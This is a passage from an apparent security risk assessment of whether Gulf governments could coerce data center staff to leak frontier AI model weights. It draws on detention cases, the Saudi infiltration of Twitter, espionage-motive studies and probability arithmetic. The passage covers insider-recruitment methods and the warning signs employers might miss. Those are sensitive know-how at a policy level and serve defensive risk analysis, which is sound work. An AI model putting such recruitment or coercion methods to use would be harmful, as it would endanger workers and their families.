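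Financial disputes can lead to even longer imprisonment. Ryan Cornelius, a British businessman, went to prison in the UAE in 2008 over a financing dispute. He completed a ten-year sentence in 2018, but the authorities extended it by 20 years over an alleged unpaid debt, according to CNA's *UN experts urge UAE to free British businessman* (2026). He was 72 when UN experts called for his release in July 2026, and he would be about 84 when the extended term ends. Few data center employees will be involved in a dispute that large, though a manager who signs loans or large contracts for an operator might be.

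### Charges over footage of Iranian strikes

The war with Iran made many more foreigners vulnerable to arrest. In March 2026, as missiles and drones hit the UAE, the authorities charged 21 people on one indictment for filming strikes or sharing footage. The number comes from the campaign group Detained in Dubai. Peters reported in CNN's *UAE charges 21 people with cybercrimes for filming and sharing missile strike* that one of them was a 60-year-old British tourist. According to the group, he filmed a missile passing overhead, and police arrested him even though he deleted the video as soon as they told him to.

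The group says the charge was using information technology to spread "false news, rumours or provocative propaganda" that might stir up the public or disturb security. Peters says the penalty is at least two years in prison and a fine of Dh200,000 (about $54,000). People who repost a video or comment on it can also face charges. In a separate case, police arrested an Indian student who had filmed an attack and, according to the group, shared the video in his family's group chat.

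The UAE's ambassador in London, Mansoor Abulhoul, said the rules were meant to keep people safe by stopping them from standing under falling debris. Governments at war also have a reason to suppress such footage, because it can help an enemy correct its aim. Prosecuting someone who has already deleted his video is not necessary for either purpose, but these reasons make it hard to treat the arrests as a mere pretext.

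Nobody has published a reliable count of the Britons arrested. In late March, Radha Stirling, who runs Detained in Dubai, put the number at "approaching 50 to 70 and possibly even more" (Dartford, *Up to 70 Brits detained in UAE over Iran attack footage*). The Foreign Office spoke of a "small number," and government sources said five Britons were receiving support and some others were understood to have been released.

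The two figures partly measure different things. Stirling estimated how many people had been detained since the war began, while the five were people getting help at that moment. Only her figure would include someone held for two nights in a police station who never called the embassy. Still, a few early releases would not explain the whole gap. Her group campaigns on the issue and gave a range with no list of names, so 70 is best treated as an upper estimate. Five is closer to a minimum because it leaves out anyone the embassy didn't know about.

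These prosecutions could easily have involved data center staff. Drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE that month, and someone had to inspect the damage. Under one government warning, residents could face legal action for photographing "security or critical sites" or sharing images of them. A technician who photographed a burned cooling unit for work could have been prosecuted.

### What each state wanted

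The table sets out the cases by what the authorities apparently wanted from the person they held.

| Person and work | Accusation | Time held | What the state apparently sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Hedges, doctoral student (UAE) | Spying for Britain | Nearly six months before bail | A confession and, by his account, Foreign Office documents | Life sentence, then a pardon after five days |
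| Ryan Cornelius, businessman (UAE) | Financial wrongdoing and an alleged debt | 18 years by 2026 | Money | Still in prison in July 2026 |
| Ahmed Al-Doush, business analyst, employer not named (Saudi Arabia) | False information online and support for terrorism | Since August 2024 | Punishment for old tweets and perhaps information about a dissident's son | Ten years, cut to five on appeal |
| Sanhan Ali Sinan, company owner (UAE) | None made known to his family | Since December 2024 | Unknown | Still in detention in late 2026 |
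| Samuel Peter Oyay, business owner and commentator (UAE) | None made known to his family | Since September 2025 | Probably an end to his criticism of South Sudan's government | Still in detention in September 2026 |
| British tourist and 20 others, employers not named (UAE) | Cybercrime over strike footage | Tourist arrested in March 2026 | An end to the spread of footage | Charged; no verdict reported |

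The cases leave little doubt that both states can take a foreigner from an airport or his home, hold him for months and tell his family and embassy little. They are much weaker evidence that either state does this to get into an employer's systems. Only Hedges reported a demand for someone else's secrets. The demand concerned a government department he didn't work for, and he is the only witness to it. Politics, speech, money or the war could plausibly explain the other cases.

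Arrest, like deportation, is a poor way to use an insider, because his employer could close his account once it noticed he was missing. The state might still get his passwords or laptop in the first few hours, but after that he would be more useful at his desk. An official would therefore do better to threaten him with arrest, or to question him overnight and send him back to work.

A threat of this kind would rarely become public. News organizations and rights groups learn about detainees when relatives speak out, and relatives have reason to do that when someone stays in prison. A technician who gave in to an official's demand would come home, so his family would have no reason to campaign. The public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often officials make such threats, but they help explain why a worker would take one seriously.

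If police arrested a data center engineer, the operator could not tell from the charge alone whether they wanted access to its systems or were only investigating his social media posts, because police could make a vague accusation about rumors or state security in either case. Hedges, Al-Doush and Sinan all reportedly faced limits on discussing their cases with visitors or on the phone, so the engineer might be unable to say what his interrogators had asked. The operator might learn more from its own logs. If they showed an attempt to use his account or badge while he was in custody, that would be strong evidence that somebody wanted access.

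## Pressure on citizens and through families

An Emirati or Saudi who works at a data center has no embassy to ask about him if he disappears, and his parents, siblings and children usually live in the country too. A foreign engineer threatened by an official might be able to resign and take his family home, but a citizen and his relatives would still live under the same government after he resigned.

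Gulf families also depend heavily on the state, which employs a large share of citizens and gives many of them housing loans, land or scholarships. Some public jobs require a security check, so an official could block the appointment of a data center employee's cousin without acting against the employee directly. The family might never learn why the application failed, and the data center operator would have no reason to hear of it.

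### Dual nationals

A second passport gives less protection than its holder might expect, because Gulf governments generally treat dual nationals on their territory as their own citizens. Saad Almadi, a retired Saudi-American living in Florida, flew to Riyadh to visit family in November 2021 and disappeared after landing. The U.S. Embassy took four months to confirm that he was in prison, according to MENA Rights Group's *Saudi-American citizen sentenced again to 3 years in prison*. Saudi authorities had arrested him over 14 tweets they considered critical of the ruling family (Foley Foundation, *Saad Almadi*).

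A court sentenced Almadi to 16 years in prison, and an appeal court raised this to 19. The authorities released him in March 2023 but did not let him leave the country. In September 2025 a court gave him a three-year travel ban and a new three-year prison term, which he did not have to serve because of his age.

Saudi Arabia lifted Almadi's travel ban two months later, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, according to AFP's *Saudis lift travel ban on US citizen sentenced for tweets* (2025). ABC News' *Dual American-Saudi citizen held in Saudi Arabia is free, son says* (2025) reports that his son credited President Trump, a White House aide and House Speaker Mike Johnson, whom the son had run into at a restaurant. Few employees could count on that kind of access, and even with it, Almadi did not get home until four years after his arrest.

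A second passport can also give an official leverage. Kuwait forbids its citizens to hold another nationality, and Saudis need permission before they acquire one. An official could threaten to act against a Saudi engineer who became a US citizen without telling his government. The official may learn of the second citizenship from the employer's personnel file.

### Losing citizenship in the UAE and Kuwait

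The UAE's 1972 nationality law lets the government withdraw citizenship, most easily from naturalized citizens. The grounds include acts the government considers dangerous to the country's security. When a naturalized man loses his citizenship, his wife and children can lose theirs too. In 2011 the UAE revoked the citizenship of seven men linked to al-Islah, an Islamist group that had called for political reform. In 2016 it revoked the citizenship of three children of Mohammed Abdul Razzaq al-Siddiq, a dissident serving a ten-year sentence. People with no other nationality become stateless and lose their passports and public benefits.

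Kuwait has revoked citizenship on a much larger scale, taking it from tens of thousands of people since 2024, including many women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. The government says it is correcting fraud and illegal dual nationality. Most of these people had no known political role, but in 2014 the government also revoked the citizenship of an opposition politician and several of his siblings.

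None of these cases involved an employer's secrets. But an engineer whose family recently acquired citizenship has good reason to take such a threat seriously, and the operator can't tell from his passport that the citizenship is recent.

### National service and the reserve

The UAE introduced compulsory military service for male citizens in 2014. It first applied to men aged 18 to 30, so most Emirati men under about 42 have probably served unless they were exempt. Afterward they join a reserve that the armed forces can recall for training or in an emergency. Women can volunteer. Kuwait and Qatar also have conscription, while Saudi Arabia does not.

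An employer can't override these duties. A reservist has to obey a recall, and he may not be free to say what he did during it. An officer could ask a recalled Emirati network engineer how the data center's systems work and present the question as a matter of national defense, which it might be after the Iranian strikes. The engineer would have to decide whether his contract with an American company allows him to refuse an officer he must obey under military law.

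Finland, Israel and Singapore also recall reservists who work for technology companies, so reserve duty alone is no reason to distrust an Emirati employee. An operator can suspend a reservist's access when a recall begins and restore it when he returns, as it might for anyone on long leave.

### How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter

The closest documented precedent for a Gulf state recruiting a technology company's staff as agents is the Saudi infiltration of Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Two employees in San Francisco looked up private details of the Saudi government's critics. Ahmad Abouammo, a citizen of the United States and Lebanon, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, was an engineer helping to keep the site running.

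In 2019 U.S. prosecutors charged both men with acting as unregistered Saudi agents. They also charged Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media marketing company and allegedly served as the go-between. A jury convicted Abouammo. Alzabarah and Almutairi had left the United States and have not stood trial, so the main account of what they did is *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), an FBI agent's filing that had to show only probable cause for an arrest.

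The recruiter was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who later became crown prince. Binasaker ran the prince's charitable foundation. He met Abouammo in June 2014 on a tour of Twitter's offices and began by asking for a verified badge for the prince's account. Passing on such requests was part of Abouammo's job.

That December the two men met in London, where Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch. They discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Abouammo began looking up the account a week later and had looked it up on seven days by the end of February, according to the court rulings in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). He also looked up an account that Binasaker had accused of impersonating a Saudi official.

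Abouammo used an internal tool called Profile Viewer, which showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can indicate where someone connects to the internet. Twitter had given the tool to people in his job so they could assess complaints and verification requests. His lawyers argued that his lookups were normal work, but according to the FBI's affidavit, which cites his former supervisor, he had no business reason to view this information.

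The trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed the data on. The circumstantial evidence included frequent calls, WhatsApp messages that investigators never recovered, and payments. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more payments of $100,000 came after Abouammo left Twitter that May.

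Before leaving, Abouammo had introduced Alzabarah to the Saudis. On May 14 Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than 12 hours to meet Binasaker, who was visiting with an official delegation. Within a week Alzabarah had begun looking up Twitter accounts. By mid-November he had viewed the data of more than 6,000 users, including at least 33 whose accounts Saudi law enforcement had named in emergency requests to Twitter.

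He viewed about 5,500 of these users on a single day in June, possibly through bulk searches. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) gives smaller numbers, with "dozens" of users over the whole period and "hundreds" during a trip to Saudi Arabia in July. Prosecutors may have left out accounts he never examined individually, but neither document explains the difference.

The best evidence that Alzabarah passed on data is a note in Binasaker's email account. On June 6 Alzabarah looked up four users within half an hour. About five hours later Binasaker saved a note on the same four, including one man's IP address and the time he had last logged in. Twitter had answered a Saudi request about that man before the login, so the login time must have come from somewhere else. The note described another of the four as "a professional" who used encryption but had once logged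 in without it.

### Whether Saudi Arabia bribed or threatened them

Abouammo received $300,000 and a watch that he tried to sell for $42,000. Alzabarah apparently hoped for a career. In notes on his Apple account, he wrote that he wanted a permanent position that would secure his family's future, complained that others were taking credit for his work, and asked whether he qualified for a reward the Saudi government was offering for information about terrorism.

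"Father's matter is trivial," he wrote in one line, adding that he had expected help with it after what he had done for them, and that a phone call to the man in charge would solve the problem. Wu's affidavit doesn't explain what the matter was or whether anyone made the call.

The note suggests that Alzabarah saw help for his father as part of his payment, which would make it a bribe. It would have been coercion only if Saudi officials had caused the father's problem or deliberately prolonged it until his son cooperated, and nothing in the court documents shows either. But a recruiter who can solve a father's problem can later threaten to leave it unsolved.

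In November 2015, after a promotion at Twitter, Alzabarah drafted a note thanking Binasaker and saying he was even happier with their work together than with his new position. He doesn't sound frightened in the note, although he may have meant Binasaker to see it.

There is slightly more evidence of pressure on Abouammo. He told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts was one reason he left Twitter, and that Binasaker was unhappy about his departure. The pressure may have been only persistence, since Binasaker called him 11 times on one day in March 2015. That September, Binasaker emailed him documents about Saudi penalties for hacking and for disclosing classified information. These could have been a veiled warning, or they may have been meant to support one of the Saudi requests and complaints that Abouammo was still passing to Twitter.

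Abouammo was an American living in Seattle by then, and after one payment he asked Binasaker whether he needed anything from Twitter. This makes it unlikely that he acted out of fear. He also had an obvious reason to tell the FBI that someone had pressured him. His lawyers later cited family issues during his time at Twitter in asking for a lenient sentence, according to Dawn's *Ex-Twitter worker gets 3.5-year US prison term for spying for Saudi Arabia*. Such problems can make money more tempting even when nobody makes a threat.

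The case is therefore strong evidence that people close to the Saudi leadership will recruit a technology company's employees, but it is weak evidence that they will use threats to do so. They also had few ways to threaten Alzabarah in San Francisco. If he had worked in Riyadh, the same recruiter could have called on officials who control passports, exit bans and prisons.

### How the scheme came to light

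Twitter learned of the scheme in late 2015, when Western intelligence officials warned its executives that the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saudis' Image Makers*. On December 2 managers confronted him. He admitted looking at accounts without authorization but said he had done so out of curiosity. They put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out.

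That evening Alzabarah, an associate and Binasaker all tried to reach the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles, who called Alzabarah back after midnight. FBI agents were watching Alzabarah. At about seven the next morning he, his wife and their daughter boarded a flight on their way to Saudi Arabia, and he emailed his resignation from the plane. Within a month he was working for Binasaker's foundation, on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

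Engadget (2018) reported that Twitter's investigation found no evidence that Alzabarah had given data to the Saudis, but that the company warned dozens of users whose accounts he had checked. An employer with good access logs can know what a worker opened without knowing who received it.

Abouammo's role took longer to discover. When FBI agents visited him in Seattle in October 2018, he claimed that the watch was cheap and that a payment from Binasaker was for consulting. He then went upstairs and created a fake invoice while they waited, as the file's metadata revealed.

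In August 2022 the jury convicted him on six counts and acquitted him on five. That December the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-Twitter employee sentenced for taking bribes to monitor ‘users of interest’*, 2022). An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentence because the judge had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' losses (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024).

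In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned former Twitter employee Abouammo's obstruction conviction for the fake invoice (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). Prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle. The court had agreed to review only one question (SCOTUSblog, *Abouammo v. United States*), and its ruling left in place his conviction for acting as a Saudi agent.

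The people whose records were stolen may have suffered more than the employees did. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, an aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account. The appeals court didn't say in its opinion whether either employee had helped identify him.

### Saad Aljabri's children

Saudi Arabia has used much harsher methods against the families of people it regards as enemies. Saad Aljabri, a former senior Saudi intelligence official, lives in Canada. In March 2020 security forces surrounded the family's home in Riyadh and took away his son Omar and daughter Sarah, both in their early twenties or younger. They held the two incommunicado until January 2021 and detained up to 40 other relatives and associates, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

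In August 2020 Aljabri sued Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in an American court, alleging that the prince had sent a hit squad to Canada to kill him. Saudi prosecutors charged Omar and Sarah a month later. A court convicted them of money laundering and attempting to escape, and sentenced Omar to nine years and Sarah to six and a half. The Middle East Democracy Center's *The Kingdom's Captives* (2025) says the authorities took them hostage to force their father to return.

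The Saudi government rejects this account. Its embassy in Washington has described Aljabri as a discredited former official who invents stories to hide the theft of billions of dollars. State-owned Saudi companies have sued him in Canada for embezzlement, which he denies. If he did steal money, prosecutors could have had grounds to ask whether his children held any of it. But that would not explain why prosecutors kept the two from their lawyer and relatives. Charges so soon after his own lawsuit also look like retaliation.

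The pressure has not brought Aljabri back. *The Case of Sarah and Omar Aljabri*, by the Saudi rights group Sanad, describes both as still in prison after more than five years. Sarah's sentence ended in September 2026 if the court counted it from her arrest, but Saudi courts often add a travel ban to a prison term.

Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi critic with asylum in Canada, says that two Saudi envoys came to Montreal in 2018 with one of his brothers to persuade him to go home. He says he declined, and that the authorities jailed two of his brothers a few months later. He recorded the envoys and gave the recordings to The Washington Post, so there is better evidence for the visit than for why the authorities jailed his brothers.

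### Whether these methods would work on engineers

An official would in some ways find it easier to pressure an engineer through his family than to pressure a critic abroad that way. Aljabri could protect his children only by returning to a government he believed wanted him dead. An engineer in Riyadh might only have to copy a file and go back to work. Because the demand is so small, the official might not need to arrest anyone and could instead delay a sister's passport or mention that a brother's government contract was under review.

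Pressure through relatives also works on some foreigners. An Egyptian or Indian engineer may have a wife and children whose visas depend on his, and a brother working in the host country on a separate permit.

Jailing a critic's relatives frightens other critics partly because people hear about it, whereas a secret source is useful only while his employer suspects nothing. If police detained an engineer's brother, the family might talk, and the engineer might be too distressed to work normally. He would also have good reason to sabotage the request, for example by copying the wrong file. Alzabarah, who seems to have wanted to help, kept supplying information for months without needing supervision.

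Exposure would also be more damaging to the host government than in the case of Almadi, a retiree who had few powerful supporters until his son found some. If an engineer reported a threat, the American operator could stop work at the site, and Washington could cut off chips that both Gulf governments have built economic plans around. These risks would deter officials only if they expected someone to find out, and a threat to a relative is easy to deny.

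Officials could therefore plausibly use quiet measures against engineers' families, but copying the Aljabri arrests would make little sense. The court records of the Twitter case and the family cases above contain no example of a Gulf official threatening a technology worker's relatives to gain access to his employer's systems. A government would probably try money, career prospects and appeals to patriotism first, especially with its own citizens, and put pressure on the family if those failed.

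### Warning signs

An employer might notice some effects of pressure, but each has a more common explanation.

| What the employer could notice | How pressure could cause it | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer opens records that his job doesn't require | An official has asked for them | Troubleshooting or curiosity |
| He logs in while on leave in his home country | Someone is directing him in person | He is catching up on work |
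| He cancels a family trip without saying why | A relative is under a travel ban | Illness, cost or a late passport |
| He returns from a reserve recall and asks for more access | An officer has told him what to get | His duties have changed |
| He introduces colleagues to an official | The official wants another recruit | Ordinary networking |

Several of these signs were present at Twitter. Alzabarah viewed thousands of accounts in one day, used his access while on leave in Saudi Arabia and connected his work laptop to the network of Almutairi's company. Abouammo introduced a colleague to Binasaker. Twitter could have found the lookups in its records, but Abouammo's contact with influential Saudis looked normal because the company paid him to talk to them.

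The rest happened on personal phones and in a bank account in Lebanon, where Twitter couldn't see it. Coercion would leave even less evidence, since a threatened employee receives no watch or money that could be traced. If the threat is against his brother, he may also believe that telling his employer would put his brother in more danger.

Monitoring families more closely would not solve this. In a company with dozens of Emirati or Saudi employees, somebody's relative will always be waiting for a passport or applying for a government job. An operator that treated each delay as suspicious would mostly harass innocent people, and would discourage anyone under real pressure from reporting it.

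## How to estimate the chance that staff are coerced

Coercion would leave few signs that an employer could see, so an operator can't wait for evidence from its own site before deciding how much protection to pay for. It has to estimate the chance in advance. Any figure will be rough, but it is easier to check if the assessor asks four separate questions:

- Can the state put pressure on the worker?
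- Would it choose to?
- Would the worker comply?
- Would his compliance be enough to get what the state wants?

The assessor estimates the chance of a yes to each question, assuming the earlier answers were yes, then multiplies the chances. Suppose a state can certainly threaten an engineer, has a 10 percent chance of choosing to, would succeed half the time, and would then get a usable file half the time. The chance that it gets a usable file this way is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. One low estimate keeps the result low, so a long list of a state's powers doesn't by itself show that the risk is high.

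Gulf governments can almost certainly put pressure on anyone who lives at or visits a site, because they can deny permits, stop people from leaving and arrest them. They have far less leverage over an administrator who works from California and has no relatives in the Gulf.

Whether a government would choose to coerce staff is much harder to judge than whether it could. Officials don't publish such plans, and there is no public record of a Gulf state threatening a data center worker to gain access. An assessor has to rely on the government's incentives and on what other states have done.

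Nobody has good figures on how often threatened workers comply. Those who refuse have little reason to say so publicly, and some comply only in part, by stalling or handing over the wrong file. A worker who complies may still be unable to do what the state demands, depending on their access and on whether the system requires a second person's approval.

### Motives in known espionage cases

Studies of spies' motives offer some evidence about how common coercion is. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. It draws mainly on press reports, books and other open sources, and groups the cases by the year each person began offending.

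| Began spying | People | Coercion was the only or main motive | Coercion played any part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 (7%) | 7 (10%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| All years | 209 | 5 (2%) | 11 (5%) |

Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209. Herbig gives two reasons for the decline in coercion. After the Berlin Wall fell, people in the West no longer had relatives trapped in Eastern Europe whom communist governments could threaten. Blackmail over homosexuality also lost much of its force as Americans became more accepting. The first reason is more relevant here, since Gulf governments control the places where data center workers and their families live.

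European cases follow a similar pattern. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of spying in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that more than half received money and that some acted under coercion, often after threats, but it doesn't give the number coerced. A less reliable secondary summary by Breached.company puts the number who received money at 41. In one well-known case, the Estonian army officer Deniss Metsavas said after his arrest that Russian intelligence had blackmailed him with a false rape accusation.

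These percentages are the share of known spies who acted under threat. That share could be 5 percent whether a country had 20 known spies or 1,000, so an operator can't use it to estimate how likely its own staff are to face coercion.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Caught American spies are an especially poor sample for the Gulf, because most of them lived in a country where the foreign recruiter did not control the police or the visa office. The number of relevant cases is also small. Herbig found that 60 percent of the 67 who began spying after 1989 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 percent of the rest, or about 16 people. Even if coercion were the main motive in 17 percent of such recruitments, there would be a 5 percent chance of finding no example among 16 cases.

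The figures can understate or overstate coercion. A coerced worker receives no suspicious payments, which makes him harder to catch, but a spy facing prison has a reason to claim that someone threatened him. Herbig warns that a spy's later account is sometimes the only evidence of his motive.

Countries also differ in how often they prosecute spies. Estonia convicted 20 Russian spies in the decade to 2019, while larger Western countries convicted very few despite major Russian blunders on their territory, according to ICDS's *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019). If an Emirati agency forced an engineer in Abu Dhabi to copy a file, the local prosecutor would work for the government that ordered the theft, so the case would probably never reach a court or appear in a study of convicted spies.

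### Recruitment at the Russian border

Russia's recruitment of people who cross its border with Estonia is a closer comparison, because the recruiters control something the travelers need. *Recruitment begins at the border* (Saar 2026) summarizes the Estonian Internal Security Service's annual report. Officers of the FSB, the Russian security service that also runs border control, pose as ordinary border guards and ask travelers about their plans and their relatives in Russia. The same officers may contact them again later. In one year, Estonia detained at least eight people working for Russian intelligence, a record, and several were dual citizens who traveled for work or family.

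In another case, a Ukrainian supplied the FSB with anonymous Estonian SIM cards without being paid. Investigators concluded that he was worried about his property and family in Russian-occupied territory. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence researcher, told Science Norway that many people in Ukraine are forced to cooperate because of family ties to Russia, or because they have already done something small that they didn't connect with Russian intelligence.

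These cases make it more plausible that workers would comply if a government had power over their families. They are weaker evidence that a Gulf government would choose to make such a threat. Russia is openly hostile to Estonia and is fighting Ukraine, so it has little goodwill to lose in either country. The UAE has more to lose, because it wants American companies to keep sending it chips and engineers.

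### How Russia and China put pressure on company staff

In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a protest-voting app from their Russian stores on the first day of parliamentary elections. The app, created by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, listed the candidates most likely to defeat the ruling party. A person close to Google told Meyer (*Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*, 2021) that the company acted after officials threatened to imprison its local employees. The day before the removal, the head of a parliamentary committee had said publicly that both companies' staff could face criminal charges.

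The threat appears to have made two of the world's richest companies give in within days. Some of the anger in Washington fell on the companies, and one senator called their decision "indefensible." A government has less reason to hold back from making such threats if it expects the companies it threatens to share the blame.

Russia threatened Google's local staff to pressure the company's leaders into doing something Google could do openly. A government that wants to steal a model needs an employee who will act without their managers' knowledge. The Russian case is therefore good evidence that states will threaten American companies' local staff, but not that they do so to create secret insiders.

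Democracies have also detained staff to get company data. In 2016, Brazilian police arrested Facebook's vice president for Latin America for refusing to hand over WhatsApp data, and he spent 24 hours in jail, according to CEPA's *Be alert Russia may be coming to get you*.

China has stopped foreign business people from leaving while it pursued their employers or associates. Richard O'Halloran, an Irish executive at an aircraft-leasing company, went to Shanghai in 2019 and could not go home for nearly three years. He faced no criminal charge himself, but the authorities wanted the company to return money that investors had lost through its owner. In July 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended travel to China after the authorities stopped one of its bankers from leaving. China's foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal case.

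There is no public evidence in either case that China demanded access to an employer's systems. The cases are relevant to the Gulf because China, like the Gulf states, wanted foreign investment and still imposed the bans. Wells Fargo's response shows that such bans have a commercial cost. A wish to keep investors probably makes governments more selective about whom they confine, but it doesn't reliably stop them from confining people.

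### The arithmetic for 30 people

A common way to turn such judgments into a number is to give each worker the same small yearly chance of giving in to coercion. Suppose 30 people have useful access, which is close to the number of administrators, server technicians and network engineers at the 148-person site. Over five years, that is 30 × 5 = 150 person-years. If each person's yearly chance is *p* and cases are independent, the chance that at least one person gives in is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰.

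- If *p* is 0.05 percent, the result is 1 − 0.9995¹⁵⁰, or about 7 percent.
- If *p* is 0.5 percent, the result is 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 53 percent.

Both values of *p* are assumptions, and nobody has the data to choose between them. A successful case is unlikely under one value and slightly more likely than not under the other.

The method also overstates how much an operator can reduce the risk by cutting staff, because it treats coercion as if it struck workers at random, like traffic accidents. Cutting the 30 people to 15 would lower the results to about 4 percent and 31 percent, almost halving the estimated risk. But a government decides whether to target a site at all, and all 30 people are safe from coercion unless it does. If it does, it can search permit files, debts and family records for the person most likely to give in.

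A better calculation starts with the chance that the state decides to try at some point in five years. Suppose each worker then has a 10 percent chance of being someone who would give in, and the state can find that person if he exists. With 30 workers, the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. With 15 it is 79 percent, and with four it is 34 percent. Multiplying by the chance that the state decides to try gives the chance that somebody gives in:

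| Chance that the state decides to try | 30 people | 15 people | 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 48% | 40% | 17% |

Halving the headcount from 30 to 15 now cuts the risk by only about a sixth, while halving the chance that the state tries cuts it by half. Headcount matters more when the group is very small. If only the site's four administrators can copy the weights, all four may refuse to do it for the state.

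The state may struggle to identify the weakest person. If it dared to approach only one worker, chosen at random, a 10 percent chance of trying would give a 1 percent total chance of coercion, whether the site had four useful people or 30. That total would still depend just as much on the state's willingness to try.

The same reasoning applies to a company with several sites in one country. A single decision in Abu Dhabi could put the staff of every site in the UAE under pressure in the same month, after years without an incident at any of them. The simple method doesn't account for this because it treats each new site as an independent risk.

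### Critics and supporters of Gulf sites

People who disagree about placing advanced AI in the Gulf are often answering different questions. Critics emphasize how much the host state could do and how little could stop it, while supporters emphasize the state's reasons not to use that power.

The critics' concern about power is well founded. In both countries, the government can detain or expel a foreigner on security grounds with little outside scrutiny. The US government also now has less visibility and legal authority in the UAE. Just Security points out that the July 2026 export rule put the UAE in the same category as longstanding NATO allies, although the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

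Just Security also points to financial ties between President Trump's family and Sheikh Tahnoun, who bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. If Emirati officials thought these ties would soften Washington's response, they might worry less about being caught coercing staff. The ties are not evidence that the sheikh would coerce anyone.

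Supporters of these data centers base much of their case on the role of American companies. When the Abu Dhabi campus was announced in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they used operators and cloud providers it approved, such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued for a "trust but verify" approach and said AI hardware was too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, described the Gulf as a "secure, US government-approved environment" from which American companies could serve Asia and Africa.

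An approved operator decides who gets an account, keeps its own records and answers to Washington, so the Emirati landlord can't simply order the operator's staff to hand over a model. But the UAE still renews those employees' residence permits. Sacks's comparison also works only for chips, since a portable drive can hold a leading model's weights.

Sacks was answering people who feared that the chips would end up in China. Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer and seven other Democrats wrote to the administration with their objections and asked for guardrails on human rights and on exports to Russia and China. Neither side was mainly discussing staff, so an assessor can't treat either side's general confidence or alarm as an estimate of how likely coercion is.

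The supporters' best argument is that Gulf governments have yet to get most of the chips they need, which gives them a strong reason to keep suppliers happy. In November 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Humain, while the Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of capacity takes roughly 500,000. The argument was stronger for the UAE when each shipment needed a license, because Washington could respond to bad behavior by quietly delaying the next shipment. Now it would have to reverse a published rule, though a different administration could do that, according to Just Security.

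If a worker exposed an attempt at coercion, the diplomatic damage to the host could be serious. Washington could restore the chip restrictions, and other American companies might withdraw their staff. But the UAE was a close and vocal supporter of the United States in the war with Iran and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in American industries, so an administration might prefer to settle the matter quietly. The host could also blame a junior official. The risk of exposure would probably do more to deter a clumsy or repeated campaign than a single deniable request for something the government badly wanted.

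### Easier routes than staff

A government can often get what it wants without threatening anyone. It can pay for access to a model and accept the developer's conditions. If it wants weights it can alter and run in secret, it can download an openly released model, which may be good enough. Officials in Abu Dhabi can ask G42 or Khazna for information about the building. A government that wants a closed model's weights can try to hack the operator from outside or offer an employee money, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter.

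These alternatives reduce the chance of coercion, but not necessarily the chance of theft, so an operator should not present a low estimate for coercion as evidence that its models are safe. The estimate may also need to rise when the operator fixes other weaknesses. If it closes off the network and keeps the landlord's technicians out of the machine halls, its own staff become one of the few remaining ways in, even though the total risk has probably fallen.

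### A provisional estimate

A reasonable starting estimate for a site in Abu Dhabi that holds frontier weights is a 10 percent chance that the state decides to try coercing staff over five years. This is a judgment, and anything from 2 to 30 percent is hard to rule out. The estimate could be lower because there are no known cases, the state has easier alternatives to coercion, and it needs American suppliers. Reasons to go higher include the value of the weights, Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees, and Matthew Hedges's claim that Emirati interrogators tried to recruit him.

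If only four administrators in the country can copy the weights, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one would give in. Suppose that half the time this happens, a usable copy leaves the site. With the starting figure of 10 percent, the chance of losing a usable copy this way over five years is 10% × 34% × 50%, or about 1.7 percent. The wider range is about 0.3 to 5 percent.

For a smaller favor, such as a report on which ministries rent machines, the state might be able to use any of the 30 people, and one who agreed to help would nearly always succeed. If the state were just as ready to use threats for this, the chance would be nearly 10 percent, with a range of about 2 to 29 percent. An operator that worries only about stolen weights could therefore overlook the more likely kind of coercion.

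### Which observations should move the estimate

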